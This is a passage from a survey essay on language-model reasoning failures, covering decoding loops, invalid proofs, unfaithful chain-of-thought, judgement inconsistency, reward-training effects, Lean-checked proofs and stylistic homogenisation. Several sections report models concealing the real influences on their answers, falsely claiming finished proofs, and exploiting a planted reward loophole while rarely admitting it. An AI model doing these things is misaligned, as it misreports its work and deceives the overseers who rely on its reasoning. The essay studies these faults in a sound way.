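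The model copying its earlier choice cannot fully explain this, because the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never takes, was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Similarly, on a divisibility problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B reached a contradiction, started again and repeated essentially the same mistake five more times.

Sampling at a positive temperature works much better against these correlated errors, because the underlying probabilities are nearly right. Accuracy rose to about 99% at every positive temperature tested, and at a temperature of 1 the answers were as short as a perfect learner's. Training on examples that favoured untried branches removed the loops even under greedy decoding.

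### Numerical loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes loops of digits from loops of whole statements. It introduces a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long divisions, square roots and logical paradoxes. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of loop for some of the models tested.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
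|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Reasoning, commercial | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | Reasoning, commercial | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, but statement loops were common only in reasoning models. The second and fourth models in the table both derive from Qwen2.5 14B, so their large difference in statement loops must come mainly from later training. Training on long solutions teaches a model to reconsider its work, and Duan and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent just before a statement loop. Numerical loops have a simpler trigger, since a long decimal expansion may contain a repeating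 pattern that the model continues past the point where it should stop.

In statement loops, the ideas began to repeat before the words did. A program that monitored the models' hidden states warned of 64% to 76% of these loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal answers. Once a loop had begun, attention helped sustain it, because the models attended mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones, and the recent ones were by then all repetitions.

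Duan and colleagues report no significant link between loops and model size, while Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. But even in Duan and colleagues' data, the total loop rate for the distilled Qwen models fell with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. Qwen3 models stayed near 30% at every size. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models in failed attempts at AIME problems. Larger size seems to reduce looping among models with similar training, but the training can matter more.

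### Training against loops

One quick remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty also damaged text that needed repetition. Under such a penalty, one Gemma 4 model replaced a standard command in the programming language Rust with one that does not exist, and ended a refusal with "I cannot help with thus".

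In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described a narrower method. It finds the token that begins the first repeat, takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own probabilities, and trains the model to prefer them at that position. On hard problems, the share of answers that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5 4B. Test scores rose because the models could now reach answers they could already produce, but too much of this training created new loops.

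After the treatment, both models scored best near greedy decoding, so higher temperatures had evidently helped them mainly by preventing loops, not by making them explore more ideas. *Jais 3* (2026) applied the same method to all six models in its Arabic-centred family, including one with 375 billion parameters, because a single looping response can stall an agent's entire task.

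## Reasoning that reads well but does not follow

Readers notice a loop immediately, but they can mistake a bad argument for a good one. For example, "341 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime" starts from a true premise but reaches a false conclusion, since 341 = 11 × 31. Proving that a number of this size is prime also requires ruling out 11, 13 and 17 as divisors. The table uses this example to distinguish four faults.

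| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Invalid step, wrong answer | "341 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime." |
| Invalid step, right answer | "347 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime." |
| After-the-fact justification | A user remarks that 341 is surely prime. The remark leads the model to agree, but the model gives the divisibility argument as its reason. |
| Inconsistent judgements | A model calls 341 prime in one answer and divides it by 11 in another. |

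Checking the final answer against a key catches the faulty step about 341 but misses the same step about 347, where the final answer is correct. An after-the-fact justification may be valid and still misrepresent how the model reached the answer. Inconsistent judgements show up only when someone asks more than one question.

### Invalid steps in olympiad proofs

Contests that require full proofs are a good place to count invalid steps, because experts read every line. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and two judges graded each proof out of seven points. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored below 5%, and their 168 attempts included one perfect proof.

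The judges also recorded the first error in each failed proof. Flawed logic was the most common kind, while algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound. In one proof, Claude 3.7 established a fact for one index and then used it for all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. Other models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern would continue. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models claimed success in all but two attempts, both by o3.

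The best models now make far fewer of these errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 edition of the same olympiad, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tests models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under a stricter rule that gives no points to a proof missing any essential step. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

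Dekoninck and colleagues test what models do when no proof exists, which contest problems can't test because they always have solutions. They collect claims that recent research papers have refuted and ask models to try to prove them. An answer earns three points for identifying the claim as false, and two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim to a true one. It earns one point for changing the claim without saying so or for changing it to another false one, and none for presenting a proof of the original. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

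GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 answers to the August 2026 questions. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October questions, which under the scoring rule means that at least 40% of its answers claimed a proof of either the false statement or an altered version of it. Yet on that month's questions that needed only a final answer, it did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 77.8% on the false statements. Skill at finding answers evidently doesn't stop a model from inventing proofs. Since these models all began with next-token training, the gap more likely comes from differences in their later training.

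### Stated reasons that are not the real ones

A model's explanation may have little to do with what produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, as the models wrote chains of thought that led to the suggested option. Of 426 explanations that supported such an answer, only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

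Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but not reliably. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that consistently says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, yet it often writes a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode on 0.04%.

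These rates are much lower than Chen and colleagues' because Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed. A model may therefore seldom have a hidden reason for its answer, but usually leave it out when it has one.

Tracing a network's internal activity can reveal such a justification being built. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would fit it.

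But written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The estimates would not have varied with the reasoning if the model had settled its answer before it began to write.

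Models may also disclose more when asked directly. The coding agents that copied insecure code usually said, when asked, that they had followed existing code, whereas the hint experiments measured only what a model disclosed without being asked.

### Judgements that cannot all be true

A model can seem consistent simply by refusing to commit itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested small open models on 204 logic exercises. In each exercise, the premises may imply a conclusion, its opposite or neither. The researchers asked two yes-or-no questions: does the conclusion follow, and does its opposite follow? If the model gives "yes" a probability of p for one question and q for the other, the two should not add up to more than 1. The size of the contradiction is

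max(0, p + q − 1).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the contradiction is 0.5. With both at 0.05, it is zero, but the model has given almost no support to either side. The table therefore also shows how often each model gave a definite verdict, which required a "yes" probability of at least 0.6 on one side and a clear lead over the other.

| Model | Exercises with a contradiction | Exercises with a definite verdict | Verdicts that were right |
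|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 79% | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 79% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 31% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 7% | 80% |

Qwen2.5 3B has the best score in the first column, but its 80% accuracy rests on about 15 verdicts. It gave no verdict on more than 90% of exercises, whether or not the conclusion followed. The contradiction rates are somewhat harsh, because they count any excess over 1, however small. These models are also old and tiny compared with the ones people now use.

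Smolin and Wilder's results for larger models are more encouraging. They chose 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions that all depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a player was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For example, a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third. A consistent model should therefore make the same choice when offered this bet as when told to act only if the probability is above 33%.

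The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, which they call the model's belief, could account for all the model's answers. They estimated the number from some answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models changed their decisions when the wording changed, and often required a higher probability when the question was posed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison, showed little of either effect.

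A consistent model can still be wrong. Each of these cases depended on a single yes-or-no fact, but moral questions are harder to reduce to one number. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites studies in which earlier models gave contradictory moral judgements when a question was slightly reworded or translated.

### How finished arguments mislead a predictor

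Next-token training favours these faults partly because people publish arguments that worked. Suppose a mathematician tries five approaches to a problem and writes up the only one that succeeds. The published text doesn't show where the other four failed. Training on such texts gives a model many examples of how a successful proof continues, but few of an author stopping to say that an approach has failed. So if the model starts on a hopeless approach, the most probable next sentence is still the next line of a proof.

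Phrases such as "it is easy to check that" can lead to the same error as the made-up report of a fracture. A mathematician normally writes this after doing the check, but a model can write it without checking anything. This would explain why o3-mini called essential steps trivial.

Published theorems are nearly always true, and their authors knew the result before writing the proof, so a request to prove something is a strong cue that a proof comes next. Dekoninck and colleagues tested three models on 56 true statements and on versions altered to be false, and let the models answer that a statement was false. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 81.3% of the true statements correctly but only 60.7% of the false ones. The other two models were also biased towards accepting statements.

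Writers often put a conclusion before its justification, as in a newspaper editorial. A model that imitates this order states its verdict in the first sentence, and every later token has to fit it. Even if the verdict came from a user's hint or an unlucky random sample, the model can still defend it, because it has learned from thousands of examples of people defending a position.

This account is plausible, but none of the olympiad studies compared models that differed only in their training objective, so they don't show that next-token prediction caused the failures. Song and colleagues cite researchers who attribute some reasoning failures to next-token prediction because it favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. Song and colleagues also list the attention mechanism, biases in human writing and post-training based on human ratings as causes. Raters who prefer agreeable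 answers could easily teach a model to accept a false theorem.

### What rewards for correct answers change

A model trained with rewards practises on its own attempts, so it can learn to recover from the dead ends that published proofs leave out. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a flawed derivation that happens to reach the right answer earns as much as a valid one.

The shortcut from the beginning of this section shows how often an invalid method can be rewarded. Suppose a model declares a three-digit number prime whenever 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it. It will be wrong about only 63 of the 900 three-digit numbers, so it will be rewarded 93% of the time. A complete test would also try the primes from 11 to 31. If these extra divisions gave the model a 10% chance of an error that made its answer wrong, the complete test would be rewarded only 90% of the time, and training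 would favour the invalid argument.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured this fault in solutions to school-level word problems. They report that, under the previous best method, 14.0% of solutions with the right final answer contained a reasoning error. Feedback on individual steps, either from people or from a model trained to imitate their judgements, reduced this to 3.4%. The feedback mainly improved the reasoning, since training on final answers alone had produced about as many correct answers. Later models solve such problems easily, but a test that compares only final answers would still not detect differences in reasoning.

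Rewarding a model for its answers also does little to make it report its real reasons. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this training at first made Claude more likely to acknowledge hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In six other training setups, the researchers planted a loophole that earned the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to use it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six setups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

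Training a model with answer-based rewards can make its reasoning harder to read, because the reward does not depend on readability. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reasoning of R1-Zero, which it trained with such rewards and no examples of readable reasoning, mixed languages and was difficult to follow. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

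Petrov and colleagues found another side effect of rewarding final answers. Developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that software can find and reward it. In one olympiad problem, the task was to find all positive integers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that these were the even numbers but then wrote "2" in the box, apparently because of a bias toward single-number answers.

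Developers can train models for clarity separately from correctness. Petrov and colleagues thought that OpenAI's models wrote the clearest solutions in 2025, although o1-pro and o3-mini both scored below 3%. Clear writing makes a proof easier to check, but it is not a sign that the proof is right.

### Checking each step with other models

One remedy is to have models check each other's proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that wrote, checked and revised its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

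The system accepted a proof only if two versions of the model gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgements. The researchers tried this rule on 300 proofs, many of them difficult to judge, and used a jury of three other companies' models as the standard. The rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When the rule required only 14 full marks out of 16, it accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones.

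More votes do not help when all the checkers miss the same error. One accepted proof relied on the false assumption that the columns of a table could be rearranged by symmetry. A counterexample shows that its answer is false, yet it received full marks in all 16 judgements and in eight more from a third version of the model. The official contest graders gave two submitted proofs only one point each, though both the system's checkers and the outside jury had rated them more highly.

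Human judgment is still a useful standard for proofs of this length. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. But few people have time to read every argument a model writes, and some arguments are too long for anyone to read.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof does not need a judge. In the language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however well the text reads.

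On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein compiled all of it, confirmed that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran every file through the kernel again. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

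This shows that a model that started with next-token training, and still writes one token at a time, can produce a very long valid argument. It also shows how much that depends on correcting errors. By LeCun's formula, with an error rate of one in a million lines, a 17-million-line proof would have about a one in 24 million chance (e⁻¹⁷) of being flawless. Lean makes such a proof feasible by identifying bad steps, so the model can replace them before building on them.

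The proof does not show that prediction alone is enough, because Claude also had extensive post-training. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also reports that the work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance. The released files contain only steps that passed, so they do not show how often Claude's unchecked steps are valid.

A dispute about the proof shows what the kernel checks. A critic named Nielsen argued that the proof was empty because one condition, apparently meant to express a geometric property, was defined as simply "True". In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) confirmed that the proof uses this definition but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. A trivially true step may puzzle a reader, but it cannot make a false conclusion follow. For example, a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 remains valid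 if someone adds the line "True is true".

Unlike the readable but flawed olympiad proofs of 2025, the Riemann proof is valid, but hardly anyone can read it. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but does not prove them.

### What Lean cannot check in ordinary prose

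Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the intended one. For *MechGeo* (2026), a model translated 43 old olympiad geometry problems into Lean. In 14 cases, the system found a counterexample to the translated statement, and experts had to repair the statement before the system could prove it. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. A related problem is that a formal proof may leave out part of the informal solution's argument, so *Magenta* (2026) adds a judge that compares the two.

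Most arguments in prose have no agreed translation into formal logic. "The drug reduced deaths, so hospitals should buy it" depends on unstated premises about the drug's price, its side effects and the alternatives. One reader may call the step invalid, while another fills in the premises without noticing. Even if someone wrote out all the premises, each would still need evidence, which a proof checker's kernel cannot assess.

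Formal checking also does not show how an argument was produced. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is just as good if someone guessed the answer first, but it matters a great deal when a model recommends rejecting a loan application. The model's stated reason, a low income, might justify the rejection even if the applicant's address was what led to the recommendation.

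## Uniform style and stock phrasing

A text can be accurate and well argued and still sound like thousands of others. For example, models use the phrase "one of the most" about three times as often as people do. The phrase is good English, so the overuse is visible only across many texts. Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training produces much of this uniform style, although its effect varies by model and habit.

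### Differences from human prose

Reinhart and colleagues (2025) had six models continue 500-word extracts of human writing for another 500 words, then counted 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises the results. Instruction-tuned models, those with post-training, used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people. An example is the second half of "The council approved the plan, marking a new era for the town". They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation". GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. A program using such features correctly identified whether a human or a particular one of the six models had written a text in 66% of cases,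 compared with 14% by chance.

Model text also repeated stock phrases more than human text in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026), which compared eight million words of each. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. For every 100 four-word sequences, the human text contained 89 different ones and the model text 69. Some of this repetition may come from the prompts used to generate the model text. Massaro also compared a 2022 "memoir" by ChatGPT with an equally long extract from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The memoir uses "as an AI" 110 times, while Adams's most frequent three-word phrase appears 22 times. That comparison is less informative, since an AI's memoir is likely to mention AI often and Adams was an unusually careful stylist.

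Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared two generations of models with the *New York Times*. Each model received a headline and the first three words of an article, and wrote the opening paragraph. The researchers then classified every grammatical construction and calculated the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of constructions of type i. Four equally common constructions give an index of 1.39. If one of them makes up 85% of the text and the others 5% each, the index falls to 0.59.

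The journalists' paragraphs from 2023 and 2025 had about equally diverse constructions, and both sets were more diverse than any model's. The newer models' constructions were less diverse than the older models'. However, the 2023 base models used a wider range of word types, such as verbs that take two objects, than the journalists did, while the newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower range. The newer models also avoided names, dates and measurements, possibly because training had discouraged statements that might be false. But the two generations differ in size, training text and prompts as well as post-training, so this comparison cannot identify the cause.

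In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied groups of linguistic features that often occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories, so they count towards a "narrative" dimension. The researchers gave 16 models the first 500 words of a text and compared each continuation with the real one. Most models wrote in a denser, more explicitly informational style that was less conversational. Human writing also became more informational in the second half of a text, so the researchers measured each model's shift relative to this ordinary variation. Some models stayed very close to the original style, and most matched it well on the narrative dimension.

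### What happens to text that models edit

An assistant can also impose its style on other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then used a separate program to turn every version into a vector representing its meaning.

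The students' revisions moved their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further in a common direction, to a region that contained no human essay. The models did this even when told to correct only the grammar. They also removed anecdotes and colloquial phrases, and roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language.

One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

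Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The editing experiment is better evidence that models change a text, because the students and the models started from identical drafts.

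### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows most directly where the narrowing begins. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama matched human text better than the instruction-tuned versions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the loss of variety in a much simpler setting, where the right amount is known exactly. When they repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of its answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, 52% of its answers were 37.

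They also asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, then measured the total variation distance between the requested and actual frequencies:

½ × Σ |requested share − actual share|.

If a model is asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time but always answers A, its distance is 0.30. The table gives averages over five such tasks.

| Model | Training | Distance from the request |
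|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2 | Plus example answers | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2 | Plus preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2 | Plus rewards for verifiable answers | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base, then much more text and code | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

OLMo 2 became less variable at every stage of post-training. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because trillions of further tokens of ordinary next-token training did not have the same effect on Qwen2.5. But post-training also begins with next-token training, on example answers. Mistral 7B's developers say they post-trained it on such examples, without human preference ratings, and its distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In these cases, the choice of examples seems to matter more than the training objective.

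All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested also missed both five-option distributions by a wide margin, and choosing a number is much simpler than writing an essay. Still, their results point in the same direction as the results on prose.

The em dash, often regarded as a sign of AI writing, fits this pattern less neatly. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve instruction-tuned models and in eight essays by humans.

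| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| People | 3.23 on average, from 0.33 to 17.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.00 |

In Llama's case, post-training reduced the habit instead of creating it. The base model used only four dashes in 8,186 words, which is weak evidence by itself, but two tuned Llama models also used none in about 40,000 words. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 likewise suggests that developers can remove a habit once they notice it. Freeburg proposes that models learn from web text in Markdown, a simple formatting language, to use dashes as dividers, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. The theory is hard to test because either result would fit it.

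### How a slight preference becomes a uniform style

Human raters comparing two answers tend to favour the more familiar one, a tendency Zhang and colleagues (2025) called typicality bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that raters favoured answers that a base model gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, because it is part of what the raters prefer.

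Post-training can greatly magnify such a preference. A common method rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose three opening lines for a story are equally good, and the model initially gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that familiarity adds 0.1 × ln P_old(y) to the reward. In the usual mathematical model of ratings, this means that raters choose the more familiar of two openings only 51% or 52% of the time. Substituting the reward into the formula gives

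P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^(1 + 0.1/β).

| Opening | Before | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 50% | 66% | 78% | 95% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 24% | 17% | 4% |
| Least familiar | 20% | 11% | 5% | 0.4% |

With β = 0.05, the new probabilities are the same as if the model had chosen among whole openings at a temperature of one third. If each rater slightly prefers the first opening, training amplifies that preference enough to make the third almost disappear, even if no rater dislikes it.

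This mechanism probably contributes to the uniform style but cannot fully explain it. Mistral's output became less varied after training on examples, apparently without ratings. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research in which some models lost most of their diversity during training on examples and others during preference training. Familiarity also does not explain why models favour things that are rare in human writing.

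### Elias in the lighthouse

One recurring character in stories written by language models is a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and a small OLMo 3 model to write a story without specifying a subject. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% contained the name Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3% of them.

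OLMo 3's developers released its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The table shows how often two of the words appear per million words of text.

| Text | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the first stage of training | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in post-training | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |

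Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 used at least one of the 11 words. The share rose at each stage, from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, but it stayed far below the share in the models' own stories. A model that simply imitated its post-training fiction would mention Elias about a fiftieth as often as these models do.

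Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction or contained adult material. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models may learn to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice. This would explain how so few documents could have so much influence. But nobody has retrained OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to test whether they caused the habit. The search shows only where the words occur in its training data. The other three models' training data are not public, so a shared source remains a guess.

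### The dispute over an "Artificial Hivemind"

The lighthouse stories show different companies' models converging on one idea. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that this is common. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one to describe a phone case, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned each answer into a vector and measured how similar two answers were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

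For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to produce two main groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. The researchers also tried min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top choice and so allows a higher temperature. With min-p, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

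In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A similarity of 0.8 is high compared with the roughly 0.11 between answers to two unrelated requests, but answers to the same request share a subject and usually a length and tone, even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that had different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original figure of 61.2% is still two to three times as high, but the excess is much smaller than the first baseline suggested.

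They also disputed that the metaphors fell into two groups. In their own 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many other images appeared less often. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. This corrects the earlier description but doesn't show that the models are varied, since one image in 80% of answers is arguably more uniform than two equal groups. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither team measured how often people would do it.

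Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about whether other remedies would work, and that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. The best rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* says that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and describes decoding methods as part of the solution alongside changes in training.

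*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) supplied the missing comparison with humans. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each prompt already answered by at least three people, and collected 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
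| From different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages. Basque was the exception, partly because some small models produced incoherent text, which made their answers look varied. The better a model was at translating into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled each other compared with people's. This correlation does not show that learning a language better reduces variety.

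The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores. The result for a single model held up when Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters, and when they counted shared strings of letters instead of comparing vectors. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models. It is therefore well established that one model's answers are more alike than those of different people, and likely that different models' answers are too. It is still unclear how much of the similarity is in the ideas and how much is in a shared tone.

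### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that always gives the most typical response will repeat the same joke when asked for one at a time, but it will give five different jokes when asked for a list, because a typical list doesn't repeat jokes.

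Jang and colleagues tested a nearly identical method on GPT-4o. When they asked it to describe a distribution instead of drawing from it, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time. The prompt had already stated the distribution, which makes this result less impressive. But the method also helped on 100 opinion-survey questions, where the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its direct estimates of the public's answers had a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it simulated 100 respondents one by one.

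Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% for a version that included a request for probabilities. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write its answers together, which lets it avoid repetition.
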